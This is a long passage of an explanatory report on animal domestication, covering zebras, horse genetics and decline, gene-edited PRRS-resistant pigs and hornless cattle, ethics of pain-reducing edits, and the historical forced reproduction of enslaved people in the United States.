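An animal has to meet every condition, so even fairly easy conditions can together exclude most species. If a species had a two-in-three chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all six would be (2/3)^6, or about 9%. That would give 13 domesticated species out of 148, close to the real number. So the explanation could work, though the calculation doesn't show that these are the right conditions.

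The main difficulty is that nobody can examine the wild ancestors as they were before domestication. Cattle seem much milder than African buffalo, but people have been selecting cattle for 10,000 years. Julius Caesar wrote that the aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, attacked people on sight and could not be tamed even when caught young. Someone with only his account would probably have counted the aurochs among the species unsuited to domestication.

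Diamond replied that people domesticated some species, including cattle and pigs, more than once in different places, which suggests that those species had something in common. He also pointed out that African peoples readily adopted cattle and sheep, so they had no general objection to keeping livestock, and that modern attempts to domesticate eland, moose and musk ox have had only limited success. These are good reasons to think that some species are easier to domesticate than others, but they don't show that the undomesticated ones were impossible to domesticate.

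Galton's own observations also suggest that an animal's temperament is not fixed. He thought the short list of domestic species was striking evidence of "the inflexibility of natural disposition", but he had also watched herders in southern Africa slaughter their wildest cattle and keep the tamest longest, so that most calves had tame parents. This practice changes a herd's disposition over time, so his conditions make more sense as requirements for starting to keep a species than as permanent limits on what it could become.

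### What the zebra projects tested

Zebras are the usual test case because they are closely related to horses. Colonists in Africa badly wanted a substitute for imported horses, many of which died of local diseases that zebras tolerate. Some zebras learned to work. In the 1890s the banker and zoologist Walter Rothschild drove a carriage drawn by zebras through London. Those zebras were tame, but he did not produce a domestic breed. Diamond thinks zebras' temper prevents their domestication, since they become dangerous as they age and tend to bite without letting go.

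Lord and colleagues object that the breeding projects all failed within a generation or two, so the projects tested whether zebras tolerate captivity and never reached domestication. In the largest project, in colonial East Africa, the vast majority of the animals died within a year without breeding. On a scale of tolerance for human disturbance, Lord and colleagues place zebras among animals that thrive where people are absent, which makes zebras harder to manage than horses.

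The time needed for selective breeding strengthens this objection. In Belyaev's fox experiment, the first pups that sought attention like dogs appeared in the sixth generation. Geneticists usually assume about eight years per generation for horses. If zebras are similar, six generations would take nearly half a century, even with selection as strict as Belyaev's.

Selection can't begin, however, if the animals die before they breed, so Diamond's condition about captive breeding still matters. It is less clear whether better care would have been enough to meet it. Wild foxes also rarely bred in captivity until fur farmers gave them better enclosures, and zoos now breed plains zebras routinely. The colonial failures are therefore weak evidence that nobody could domesticate zebras, but they do show that starting would have taken considerable resources. Anyone who could keep horses or cattle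 had little reason to commit those resources, and motor vehicles soon removed much of the remaining demand.

### Whether usefulness came first

An animal may remain wild because people can't keep it or because nobody wants to. Penn Museum's *Wild Animals Ain't So Wild, Domesticating Them Not So Difficult* argues that people could have domesticated many island birds and sea otters immediately if anyone had wanted to, because the animals had so little fear of people that hunters could walk up and club them. That claim is too strong, because a fearless animal can still be hard to feed, and a sea otter eats about a quarter of its own weight in seafood every day. But the example does show that some species could have stayed wild because nobody wanted to keep them.

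Galton thought an animal needed to be useful to be domesticated, because pets become less appealing as they grow up. He told of a Shetland fisherman who raised an affectionate young seal. As an adult it pushed the children and snapped at visitors, so the fisherman dropped it in a stormy sea far from home. It found its way back, and a visiting hunter later shot it. Galton supposed that if seals had been useful, the fisherman would have caught more of them and perhaps started a breed.

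Galton also did not think food was the earliest reason to keep a herd. When he travelled in what is now Namibia, chiefs valued their oxen for their stateliness and colour, seldom killed them and would hardly sell them at any price. He suggested that herds began as a chief's possessions and became a food reserve later. But these people had inherited cattle that others had domesticated thousands of years before, so their attitudes are poor evidence about the first herders.

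Evidence from excavations fits Galton's suggestion fairly well for chickens, which people kept long before eating them regularly. It fits badly for sheep and goats, because people managed them for meat from the start, though woolly fleeces came thousands of years later. In most cases people probably had some initial reason to tolerate or keep the animals, but the use that eventually made a species numerous often came later.

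"Useful" has to mean something narrower than "wanted for any reason", or the condition is true by definition. It's easier to test whether people keep a species after its main use disappears. In *Inquiries into Human Faculty*, Galton predicted that the spread of civilisation would gradually destroy the species that had stayed wild, as "useless consumers of cultivated produce". Horses provide a test for a species that was already domesticated when it lost its main use.

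### The horses that replaced the others

Researchers usually place the horse on the directed route, because people who already kept sheep and cattle captured it for transport. The earliest evidence suggests a beginning that fits this route less neatly. It comes from Botai, a settlement in Kazakhstan from about 3500 BCE. The people there had no domestic animals except dogs, and 99% of the animals they ate were horses. *Horse genetics, archaeology, and the beginning of riding* (Anthony, Trautmann and Heyd, 2026) reviews signs that they also corralled and milked horses. Five of 19 measurable teeth had wear like that found in horses ridden with rope bits in experiments. William Taylor and Christina Barrón-Ortiz reject this evidence and think the people of Botai hunted wild herds. If the people of Botai did manage horses, they probably began with meat and milk, which is closer to the prey route.

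*The origins and spread of domestic horses from the Western Eurasian steppes* (Librado, Khan and colleagues, 2021) compared 273 ancient genomes and traced modern domestic horses to the lower Volga and Don rivers, in what is now southern Russia. Before about 3000 BCE, horses in different regions were genetically distinct. The Volga-Don lineage became widespread after about 2200 BCE and replaced almost every other population in Eurasia over the following centuries. Its expansion in Asia coincided with the spread of spoke-wheeled chariots.

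Domestication helped one lineage of horses at the expense of nearly all the others. The Botai lineage survives only as Przewalski's horse, which zoos saved from extinction and later returned to Mongolia. Traces of the native European lineage lasted into the nineteenth century in the tarpan, a free-living steppe horse. People were presumably better off with the successful lineage, but its spread left the species with fewer distinct populations.

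Geneticists later found that around 2200 BCE breeders began mating close relatives and breeding horses younger. Both are signs that people were choosing the mates, and breeding horses younger also let them expand a herd faster. Anthony and colleagues point out that breeding ages had already fallen at Botai more than a thousand years earlier, so this kind of control was not unique to the successful lineage.

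Anthony and colleagues also dispute 2200 BCE as the start of horse domestication. The Yamnaya, herders who lived on the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas from about 3200 to 2600 BCE, kept direct ancestors of today's horses. Chemists found horse fat on 37% of the potsherds they analysed from an early layer of one large settlement. Tartar on the teeth of two people contained proteins from horse milk, and some skeletons had changes that the team attributes to habitual riding. The milk sample is very small, and other activities can cause some of the skeletal changes. Together, though, these finds make it likely that people managed horses well before 2200 BCE, even if few rode.

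### Genes tied to riding

In 2025 Xuexue Liu and colleagues tracked more than 260 genetic variants known to affect horses' bodies or behavior through ancient and modern DNA, looking for changes that early breeders had favored. According to *Integrative Advances in Equine Genomics* (2026), selection near the gene *ZFPM1*, which is linked to behavior, began about 5,000 years ago. Strong selection at another gene, *GSDMC*, followed about 4,750 years ago, and the favored version was common by about 4,150 years ago.

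The *GSDMC* variant affects a horse's body shape. *Animal domestication*, from the French national research centre CNRS, reports that a change to the gene in mice produced a flatter spine and better coordination. Liu and colleagues infer that the *GSDMC* variant made horses easier to ride, and that the *ZFPM1* variant probably made them more docile.

Some arithmetic shows how strong the selection was. Six hundred years is about 75 horse generations. Suppose the *GSDMC* variant rose from 1% of gene copies to 90% in that time. The odds of picking the variant, meaning its share divided by the share of the alternatives, would rise from 1/99 to 9, an increase of about 890 times:

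(1 + s)^75 ≈ 890, so s ≈ 0.095

Each copy of the variant would have to leave about 9.5% more copies per generation than the alternative. That is very strong selection by natural standards, but breeders could achieve it by modestly favouring the better mounts, without knowing anything about genes.

The link to riding is still an inference. Geneticist Samantha Brooks, quoted in Science News' *Horses may have become rideable with the help of a genetic mutation*, calls it "a really resounding case of circumstantial evidence". Ludovic Orlando, one of the researchers, says the team may have missed other genes, and that new ways of handling horses could have mattered too. The dates don't settle the argument about the Yamnaya either. Anthony and colleagues note that the method tends to date the start of selection too late, and take the results to mean that people were already riding before 2700 BCE.

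If centuries of breeding made horses calmer and stronger in the back, modern riding horses are a misleading standard for judging zebras. Wild horses may also have been poorly suited to riding when people first caught them.

### After the engine

By the early twentieth century, horses and mules did most of the heavy work on American farms. Engines took over that work within a few decades, and economists often cite this episode when they ask whether machines could displace human workers. The US census recorded the following numbers on farms, in millions.

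| Year | Horses | Mules | Tractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 19.8 | 4.2 | almost none |
| 1920 | 19.8 | 5.4 | 0.25 |
| 1930 | 13.5 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| 1940 | 10.1 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| 1950 | 5.4 | 2.2 | about 3.5 |
| 1959 | 3.0 (with mules) | | 4.7 |

The number of horses and mules on farms fell by 88% between 1920 and 1959. Horses in towns disappeared sooner, as trucks and cars replaced them. The census counted about 3.2 million horses off farms in 1910 and 1.7 million in 1920.

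Horses were as strong as ever when tractors replaced them. Suppose a team cost $200 a year to feed and look after, and a tractor could do the same work for $150. No farmer would then pay more than $150 for the team's work, so the team would lose money however well it pulled. Around 1920, American farmers also used roughly 90 million acres, about a quarter of their harvested cropland, to grow feed for horses and mules. With a tractor, they could grow crops for sale on that land.

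Tractors took decades to replace horses and mules because early models were clumsy and couldn't cultivate between rows of growing crops. Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, attribute the delay mainly to the gradual improvement of tractors and to low farm wages, which gave farmers less reason to save labour. Mules lasted longer than horses, partly because cotton farms in the South mechanised late. Nearly all mules are sterile, so their numbers depended on people continuing to mate donkeys with mares.

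Farmers got rid of much of the surplus by breeding fewer foals. If a farm horse lives for 15 to 20 years, 5 to 7% of a herd of constant size dies each year. The number of horses and mules fell by about 3% a year in the 1920s and 1930s, so farmers needed to breed only about half as many animals as they lost. In the 1940s the decline reached 6% a year, so births must have almost stopped. The 10% annual decline of the 1950s was faster than ordinary deaths in a herd of mixed ages would allow. The remaining animals were old by then, and some went to owners who did not farm, but slaughter must also have contributed.

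Slaughter had become an industry much earlier. In the 1920s Chappel Brothers, an Illinois company, began canning horse meat as dog food under the name Ken-L Ration, and buyers rounded up free-roaming horses in the West to supply the trade. Slaughter continued after farms stopped using horses. The last American horse slaughterhouses closed in 2007, but the US Government Accountability Office found in *Horse Welfare* (2011) that exports for slaughter to Canada and Mexico then rose. About 138,000 horses were exported for slaughter in 2010, so nearly as many American horses were being slaughtered as before the closures.

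Recreation prevented the population from falling further, although farms now have almost no work for horses. The American Horse Council, an industry group, put the total at 9.2 million in 2005 and a little over 6.6 million in 2023, most of them kept for riding, showing or racing. These totals include horses that don't live on farms, so comparing them directly with the 1959 census exaggerates the recovery.

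People still wanted horses, but often of different breeds, because they had much less use for those bred to pull ploughs. American breeders registered only 85 Percherons, a heavy draft breed, in 1954, while lighter riding breeds such as the Quarter Horse multiplied. In England, breeders registered just nine foals of the Suffolk Punch, another draft breed, in 1966.

The loss of farm work therefore explains most of the decline in horses in the United States, but the species didn't need farm work to survive there. Many people enjoy riding a living animal, and engines could not easily replace that use. Riding supported a smaller population, and demand for it depends on how much money people have to spare. A species used only for hauling would have had much worse prospects.

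### Horses without people

Lord and colleagues class horses as human exploiters rather than domestic animals, because free-living herds in North America sustain themselves without owners. The National Research Council, in *Using Science to Improve the BLM Wild Horse and Burro Program* (2013), found that most herds on public land in the American West grow by 15 to 20% a year, fast enough to double in four or five years.

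These herds have some advantages that their ancestors lacked. Wolves are absent from most of the herds' range, although mountain lions kill many foals in a few places. The American West also suits horses, which evolved in North America and lived there until about 10,000 years ago. But the herds survive droughts and hard winters mostly without feed or veterinary care, so the evidence for self-sufficiency is much stronger for horses than for dogs or broiler chickens.

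People still decide how many of these horses may live there. Congress protected them in 1971, after decades of roundups for slaughter. In 2025 the Bureau of Land Management estimated that about 73,000 wild horses and burros lived on the land it manages, nearly three times the number it considers sustainable. It removes thousands in most years, gives some mares contraceptives, and keeps more than 60,000 animals in corrals and rented pastures at public expense.

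## Gene-edited pigs and cattle

The gene variant that seems to have made horses easier to ride took about 600 years to become common, and breeders could favour it only because some horses already carried it. *Genome editing* changes chosen letters of an animal's DNA, so breeders can introduce a variant in a single generation, even one that no animal of the species has. The edited farm animal with the most regulatory approvals is a pig that resists porcine reproductive and respiratory syndrome (PRRS).

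### How the virus infects a pig

PRRS appeared in the United States in the 1980s. It causes late abortions and stillbirths in sows and breathing trouble in young pigs, and weakens their immune systems, so bacterial infections often follow. The University of Edinburgh's *Gene-edited pigs approved for US market* puts the cost to farmers in the United States and Europe at about £1.75 billion a year. The weakened virus in live vaccines can become harmful again, and the vaccines often give little protection against unrelated strains, according to *Molecular breeding of pigs in the genome editing era*. Conventional selection has not worked either, because breeders have found no natural gene version that makes pigs tolerate the PRRS virus.

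The virus multiplies inside macrophages, immune cells that engulf microbes and debris. These cells carry a protein called CD163, which helps clear haemoglobin from the blood and consists largely of nine similar segments. Once inside a macrophage, the virus needs the fifth segment to release its genetic material. Burkard, Lillico and colleagues (2017), in *Precision engineering for PRRSV resistance in pigs*, removed only that segment. The pigs' macrophages resisted both main types of the virus, and the rest of the protein still worked.

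Genus, a British animal-breeding company, makes the same change with CRISPR-Cas9, an enzyme that cuts DNA where it matches a short piece of guide RNA. Genus uses two guides, so the enzyme cuts on both sides of the stretch that codes for the fifth segment. The cell then joins the cut ends, leaving out the DNA between them. The pig loses 414 of its roughly 2.8 billion letters of DNA and gains none, according to Cochrane (2026), in *Farmscape for January 6, 2026*.

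### From edited embryos to a resistant herd

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) summarised its review of Genus's breeding scheme and trials in *Freedom of Information Summary NADA 141-609* (2025). Genus injected the CRISPR components into fertilised eggs and implanted the embryos in sows to produce founder pigs. Different cells in one founder can carry different edits, so the company mated eight founders with ordinary pigs and tested the offspring. It had identified 182 other places in the genome where the enzyme might cut by mistake, and found changes at two of them in some founders. It bred only from offspring that had not inherited these changes.

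Those offspring had one edited copy of the gene and one normal copy. When Genus mated them with each other, about a quarter of the next generation had two edited copies, and only these pigs resist the virus. At about a year per generation, the first resistant pigs would be born a little over two years after the injections. Slaughter pigs are usually crosses between several lines, and both parents must pass on the edit, so Genus edited four lines.

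In the three main trials, researchers gave the virus to 114 pigs with two edited copies and 118 pigs with one or none. They counted a pig as resistant if its blood contained neither the virus nor antibodies against it after 21 days. The pigs with two edited copies resisted every strain except KS06, which infected all but two or three of the 26 pigs exposed to it (the FDA's tables disagree on the number). A single edited copy gave no protection.

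These trials are strong evidence that the edit blocks the common American strains. The FDA considered KS06 a low risk because it hardly circulates in the United States. But KS06 can infect pigs that lack the fifth segment, and widespread use of resistant pigs would give strains like it an advantage, since the others could no longer spread. Genus must report any such infections.

In *Pigs lacking the SRCR5 domain of CD163 protein demonstrate heritable resistance* (2024), Nesbitt, Galina Pantoja and colleagues, who all worked for Genus, looked for side effects in one of the four lines. They raised 55 edited and 55 unedited pigs together and found no convincing differences in growth, health or meat. The evidence on fertility is thinner because it comes from only six edited sows, which averaged 11.8 live piglets, and six unedited sows, which averaged 13.0. With so few litters, the study could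 easily have missed a real difference of two piglets. The FDA also had data from the other lines and judged reproduction to be normal.

### Approval and sales

The FDA approved the edit on 29 April 2025. The agency regulates the alteration, though not the pig itself, under the law on animal drugs, so Genus had to show that the edit worked and was safe for pigs and for people who eat them. Colombia, Brazil, Argentina and the Dominican Republic decided to treat the animals like any other pigs, according to PIC (2026), the Genus subsidiary that breeds them. Canada approved them in early 2026, and Genus' *Preliminary Results* (2026), published that September, also list Uruguay and Peru. European law is much stricter, and *The Complex and Diverse Genetic Architecture of the Absence of Horns (Polledness)* traces its limits on such techniques to a court ruling in July 2018.

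A product that farmers export needs approval in more than one country. PIC said in its Canadian announcement that it wanted to protect global trade before it began sales. Genus' *Annual Report 2026* (2026) says the company is still seeking approval in Mexico and Japan, major buyers of American pork, and in China. It describes commercialisation as beginning in "certain Latin American countries".

Genus also reports that 94% of consumers in its own research are open to buying pork from edited pigs, though this does not mean they prefer it. Canada does not require a label on the meat, and in June 2026 the pork producer duBreton began labelling its own products as free of cloning and gene editing (duBreton, 2026).

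### Hornless cattle by crossing and by editing

Dairy farmers usually destroy calves' horn buds with a hot iron or a caustic paste so that the adult animals don't injure each other or their handlers. The procedure is painful, and only about half of the producers who do it use pain relief, according to *A deletion at the polled PC locus alone is not sufficient*. Some cattle never grow horns because they carry at least one copy of a natural variant, which is common in beef breeds such as Angus but rare in Holsteins, the main dairy breed.

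Suppose a breeder moves the variant by crossing an Angus bull with Holstein cows, then keeps mating the hornless offspring with Holsteins. Each cross halves the Angus ancestry. If a Holstein gives 10,000 kilograms of milk a year and an Angus would give 2,000, the expected yield after *n* crosses is:

yield = 10,000 − 8,000 × (1/2)^n

| Crosses | Years, at two per generation | Angus ancestry | Expected yield |
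|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 6,000 kg |
| 2 | 4 | 25% | 8,000 kg |
| 3 | 6 | 12.5% | 9,000 kg |
| 4 | 8 | 6.3% | 9,500 kg |
| 5 | 10 | 3.1% | 9,750 kg |

These animals still have only one copy of the variant, so half their calves with horned mates would grow horns. Mating them with each other produces some calves with two copies, but brings the total time to about 12 years. An edited Holstein bull could have two copies from the start and be ready to breed in about two years. All his calves would be hornless, and his daughters would have no Angus ancestry to reduce their milk yield.

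The real advantage of editing is smaller, because a few Holsteins are already hornless and breeders can spread the variant from them. But to do so, breeders must often pass over horned bulls that are better in other traits. Mueller, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Gene Editing Versus Conventional Breeding to Introgress the POLLED Allele*, simulated this choice for Australian beef cattle. Favouring hornless bulls slowed improvement in other traits, and editing the best bulls each year largely prevented this slowdown. Breeders would need to edit many bulls, since a breed descended from one or two would soon become inbred.

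Editing could speed up other breeding too. *Advances in genome editing for improved animal breeding* cites an estimate that adding editing to conventional selection could quadruple the response over 20 generations. That requires knowing which DNA changes to make, but milk yield and growth depend on thousands of variants with tiny effects, and geneticists have identified few of them.

### The bacterial DNA

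In 2016 the American company Recombinetics and its collaborators reported producing two hornless dairy bulls by editing a bull's cells and cloning them. This edit was harder than the one in the pigs because it adds DNA. The hornless variant replaces ten letters with a 212-letter duplicate of nearby sequence, so the researchers had to supply a template for the cell to copy. They put it on a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA.

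The researchers sequenced the bulls' genomes and reported no unintended changes. In 2019, FDA scientists reanalysed the data from one bull and found that his cells had inserted the plasmid, including its genes for antibiotic resistance, as well as the template. The original search had compared the bull's DNA with the normal cattle genome, which contains no plasmid, so it was badly suited to finding one.

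Researchers at the University of California, Davis had by then mated this bull with horned cows. *Genomic and phenotypic analyses of six offspring of a genome-edited hornless bull* reports that all six calves were hornless and healthy. Only one of the bull's two edited copies contained the plasmid, so some calves inherited it and others didn't. Breeders could have removed this bacterial DNA by breeding only from calves without it, as Genus did with the unintended cuts in its pigs. The plasmid DNA in the bulls is a reason to check edited animals thoroughly, but it isn't evidence that editing harmed them.

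### Short-haired cattle

In March 2022 the FDA cleared two gene-edited beef cattle with short, sleek coats, and their descendants, for use as food. It judged the risk low enough that the developer, Recombinetics subsidiary Acceligen, did not need formal approval for the edit. The edit shortens the receptor for the hormone prolactin and imitates the natural *slick* variants of some Caribbean and Latin American cattle.

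Evidence that a slick coat helps comes from conventionally bred animals. Serdal Dikmen and colleagues (2014) studied Holsteins in Florida that had inherited the variant from Senepol cattle, a Caribbean breed. In summer the slick cows had lower body temperatures than ordinary Holsteins, and their milk yield fell less.

### What the edits are for

Supporters of livestock editing usually present it as a way to spare animals harm. PIC says PRRS causes "needless suffering and premature death" and more than doubles the need for antibiotics. Hoard's Dairyman reports that in 2023 a similar project in cattle produced a calf resistant to bovine viral diarrhoea virus.

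Critics worry that disease resistance will let farmers keep animals in worse conditions. Crowding increases losses from disease, so a pig that can't catch PRRS may make crowding cheaper. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, warned in *Genome Editing and Farmed Animal Breeding* (2021) against using breeding to help animals endure poor conditions.

Edits are hard to sort into good and bad because the same edit can help or harm animals, depending partly on what farmers do afterwards. A slick coat relieves heat stress in cows that already live in the tropics, but it also makes it more profitable to move dairy breeds to places where they would otherwise suffer from the heat. Hornless cattle are spared the pain of dehorning, but they also need less space at the feeding trough, so farmers can give them less.

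The worry about PRRS seems real but limited. The virus was already widespread while pig farming became more intensive, and Nesbitt and colleagues report that more than 60% of American sow farms can be positive for it. If the disease did not stop farmers from crowding pigs, removing it may not lead to much more crowding. Resistant pigs are too new on the market for anyone to have measured their effect on crowding. A limit on how many pigs a farmer may keep in a given space would protect most of the benefit, but the FDA's approval does not include one.

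### Animals that suffer less

Some philosophers have considered a more radical change, reducing the animals' ability to suffer while leaving the farm as it is. Paul Thompson's *The Opposite of Human Enhancement* (2008) discusses a strain of hens that are born blind and seem less troubled by crowding than sighted hens. If what matters is the birds' suffering, farmers apparently ought to keep blind hens, yet most people find the idea repugnant. Thompson presented this as a puzzle about our moral views and did not recommend blind hens.

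In *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock* (2009), Adam Shriver argued that if people are going to keep animals on factory farms anyway, they should replace them with animals that mind pain less. He distinguished sensing a pain, including its location and strength, from minding it. Some people with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain, say that they still feel pain but that it no longer bothers them. Researchers had also disabled two genes that affect signalling in this region in mice. The mice still pulled away from sudden heat but showed fewer signs of lasting pain.

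One objection is that pain protects animals. People born unable to feel it often injure themselves badly, and some die young. Shriver's proposal partly meets this objection because the edited animals would still sense an injury and flinch. But an animal may rest a broken leg only because using it is unpleasant, so the edit could still make injuries worse.

The proposal also covers only part of what farm animals endure. A broiler breeder hen on restricted feed is hungry, and a sow in a narrow crate can't turn round. An edit that dulled pain would probably leave hunger, fear and boredom much as they were. Further edits might reduce those too, but each would remove more of what the animal can enjoy or want.

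I think the hardest problem is checking that the edit worked.

Researchers judge pain in animals mostly from behavior, so an edit that stopped animals from showing pain could look the same as one that stopped them from minding it. Farmers also rely on limping and other signs to notice sick animals. If an edit removed these signs but not the suffering, the animals would be worse off and nobody would know. Testing what an animal will work to avoid would help show whether it still suffers, but would not prove it either way.

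Other critics say that people should change the farms instead. Shriver agreed that this would be better, but pointed out that meat consumption had kept rising despite decades of argument against factory farming. His reply depends on a prediction that reform will keep failing. The edit could help make that prediction come true, because consumers who believed the animals no longer suffered would have less reason to demand better conditions.

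Some people would object even if the edit worked perfectly, because they think reshaping an animal's nature to suit a cage wrongs the animal. Bernard Rollin rejected this view in *The Frankenstein Syndrome* (1995). He held that people must respect an animal's existing nature but may change the nature of its descendants, as long as the new animals are no worse off than their parents would have been. By that standard, the pig that resists PRRS is acceptable, and a hen that doesn't mind crowding would be too, in principle. But the standard is low when the parents live on a factory farm, since an animal can be better off than they were and still have a bad life.

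## Forced reproduction of enslaved people in the United States

Between 1790 and 1860, the number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 to nearly four million. Before the Civil War, defenders of slavery often argued that such rapid growth showed that enslaved people were not badly treated. Yet the law allowed owners to sell them, whip them and take away their children. This report includes the case alongside those of farm animals because the population grew while other people owned its members and profited when they had children. Unlike the animals, many enslaved people later described what owners had done to them.

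### Growth without new captives

The American Social History Project's *Background Information on Slavery in the U.S* gives the census totals in this table. The last column shows the average yearly growth since the row above.

| Year | Enslaved people | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 697,621 | |
| 1820 | 1,538,022 | 2.7% |
| 1840 | 2,487,355 | 2.4% |
| 1860 | 3,953,760 | 2.3% |

Congress banned the import of captives starting on 1 January 1808. *Slavery*, by Engerman, Sutch and Wright, attributes almost all later growth in the enslaved population to births exceeding deaths. Roughly 11 million captives reached the Americas, and traders took only about 450,000 of them to what became the United States. By 1860, almost nine times that number were enslaved there, about half of all the enslaved people in the hemisphere.

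In most Caribbean colonies deaths exceeded births, and planters kept up their workforce by buying new captives. Without them, the enslaved population would commonly have shrunk by about a fifth each decade. *Medical Statistics*, a journal notice from 1837, summarises A. M. Tulloch's finding that one in 36 enslaved people in the British West Indies died each year, compared with one in 51 people in England. Tulloch blamed the decline on deaths and denied that slavery itself was responsible. Later historians have put more weight on low birth rates, and they usually link both these and the deaths to the exhausting work of growing sugar.

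### How the law made births profitable

Under English common law, a child took its father's status. Elizabeth Key, the daughter of an Englishman and an enslaved African woman, won her freedom in a Virginia court partly because of who her father was. A few years later, in 1662, Virginia's assembly responded to doubts about the status of children with English fathers by ruling that children would be "bond or free only according to the condition of the mother" (reproduced in Macmillan's *Virginia Slave Law, 1662*).

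English law already assigned a calf to the owner of the cow, and Virginia's 1662 act applied the same rule to the children of enslaved women. Each birth gave the owner another person to sell, whoever the father was. A white man who raped a woman he owned could therefore keep their child as property or sell the child.

The economists Alfred Conrad and John Meyer estimated in 1958 what these births were worth to owners. On typical cotton land, a man's labour gave his owner a return of 4.5 to 6.5% a year. The return on a woman was 7 to 8%, because it included the value of her children. Engerman and colleagues put the market value of all enslaved people at $291 million in 1805 and more than $3 billion in 1860. Over that period, the number of enslaved people almost quadrupled and their average price almost tripled.

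Owners in older states such as Virginia and Maryland, where the soil was poorer, sold many enslaved people to the new cotton states further south and west. According to Macmillan's *The Upper South Exports Slaves*, more than a million people had been moved by sale or with their owners by 1860. Sutch's *The Economics of African American Slavery* (2018) calculates that an enslaved teenager in Virginia in 1850 had an 11 to 14% chance of being sold to a trader within ten years. In a sample of 5,785 sales in New Orleans, only 40 involved a husband and wife sold together.

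### The dispute over "slave breeding"

Abolitionists accused owners of breeding people for the market, partly to answer the argument that the fast growth of the enslaved population proved good treatment. Historians still argue about the charge, in part because they define "slave breeding" differently. Pritchett (2017) reviews *The American Slave Coast*, in which Ned and Constance Sublette count as a slave breeder everyone who profited from the enslavement of children at birth. Pritchett objects that this would include practically every owner. He says most scholars reserve the term for methods like those of animal breeders, such as choosing who mates with whom. Sutch (1986), in *Slave Breeding*, uses a definition between the two, in which owners interfere in enslaved people's sexual lives to increase births, and succeed.

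In 1918 the historian Ulrich Phillips, an apologist for slavery, wrote that he had found no evidence of owners breeding enslaved people for sale. Frederic Bancroft and Kenneth Stampp later found plenty of evidence that owners tried to raise the number of births. Owners paid more for women they thought were fertile and rewarded women who had children, and some punished women who had too few. There is also evidence that some owners broke up childless couples or forced new partners on the women.

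Richard Sutch looked for effects of this pressure in records of 2,588 farms from the 1860 census. He found that women in the selling states had 323 children under 15 for every 1,000 years of prime childbearing age, compared with 260 in the buying states. The highest figure known for any population is 371, from the Cocos Islands in the Indian Ocean. Other researchers found that enslaved women typically had their first child about two years earlier than white women in the South. Short gaps between births also raised the number of children, perhaps because owners had mothers wean early and return to the fields, and breastfeeding delays the next pregnancy.

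These figures are consistent with coercion, but people who married young and had enough to eat could also have had this many children. Sutch therefore looked at the ratio of women to men. Farms with at least one enslaved woman had about 1.3 women for each man in the selling states and 1.2 in the buying states. Women worked in the fields too, so an owner with more women could harvest much the same crop and also own more children. In the selling states, farms with two or three women for each man had over a third more children per adult than farms with equal numbers of women and men.

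That increase is about what a higher share of women would produce on its own. If every woman has the same number of children, raising the share of women among the adults from a half to two-thirds raises the number of children per adult by a third. Owners could raise that share by buying and selling people, without choosing anyone's partner. The imbalance also can't explain why the whole enslaved population grew so fast, since the selling states as a whole had about as many enslaved men as women. Many of the missing men worked outside farming or were the only enslaved person on a small farm. Sutch's ratios are better evidence that owners wanted to own more children than that they forced particular people to have them.

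Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman called slave breeding a myth in *Time on the Cross* (1974), their economic history of American slavery. They argued that owners' interference could have had little effect on population growth, and that it would have lost owners money by destroying enslaved people's willingness to work. Sutch and Herbert Gutman replied that Fogel and Engerman had taken the very high birth rate as given, when interference might have helped to produce it. Measuring the effect of interference would require knowing what the birth rate would have been if owners had left people alone, which nobody can observe. Sutch and Gutman also pointed out that there was no evidence for the claim about willingness to work.

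Fogel and Engerman also denied that white men often raped enslaved women. As evidence, they noted that the 1860 census listed no enslaved women among Nashville's prostitutes. But that census did not record enslaved people's occupations, so it would have listed none even if there had been hundreds.

Engerman later argued more convincingly that owners who left families alone might have had the most births. Women had more children on farms with equal numbers of men and women, which gives this argument some support. Sutch replied that owners cared about the number of children per worker, counting men as well as women, and that this was higher where women outnumbered men.

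Sutch took part in this dispute, so his summaries are not neutral, but his conclusions are fairly moderate. He thinks a minority of owners interfered directly, that this probably raised the population's growth rate, and that most women escaped the worst abuses. There is strong evidence that some owners forced enslaved people to have children, but the effect on national population growth is much less certain because, as Pritchett points out, nobody knows how many owners did it.

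### What formerly enslaved people said

Much of the direct evidence comes from interviews that a federal programme conducted in the 1930s with people who had lived under slavery. The historian Paul Escott found that a significant fraction of them described arranged marriages, forced mating or other sexual abuse. One interviewee, Maggie Stenhouse, said that owners weighed and tested certain men, rented them, and put them in a room with young women.

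Rose Williams told an interviewer in Texas that she was about sixteen when her owner ordered her to live with a man named Rufus. She drove him off with a poker. Her owner then threatened to whip her and reminded her that he had bought her together with her parents, sparing the family from separation. She gave in and had two children. After emancipation she made Rufus leave, and she never married.

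Historians had treated such accounts cautiously because the speakers were old, had mostly been children under slavery and were sometimes repeating what relatives had told them. Most of the interviewers were white, and the interviews took place in the segregated South. The speakers therefore had good reason to leave out abuse by white families, so the interviews could easily understate it.

More recent historians have relied more on this testimony. In *Slave Breeding* (2012), Gregory Smithers traces how African Americans remembered forced reproduction and passed on accounts of it while academic historians dismissed the subject. Daina Ramey Berry's *The Price for Their Pound of Flesh* (2017) follows the prices owners put on people from before birth until after death, and contrasts them with the value enslaved people placed on themselves. In *Rethinking Rufus* (2019), named after a man in Rose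 Williams's account, Thomas Foster argues that historians have overlooked sexual violence against enslaved men, and that a man whose owner ordered him to have sex with a woman may have had no real choice either. These books don't establish how many owners forced people to reproduce, but they show that counting only organised breeding for sale would leave out much of the coercion people described.

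Owners also had power over women they never forced to have children. Sutch writes that these women knew an owner could legally do to them what he had done to others, and that their best protection was to marry early and have many children. An owner could therefore profit from the threat without carrying it out. Philosophers who define freedom as the absence of a master are concerned with this kind of power.

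### Population growth and child deaths

The argument from numbers was strongest as a comparison with the Caribbean. Enslaved people probably did live longer in Virginia than on West Indian sugar estates, but this shows only that conditions in Virginia were less deadly. As with the early farmers, a high birth rate could make the population grow despite very high mortality.

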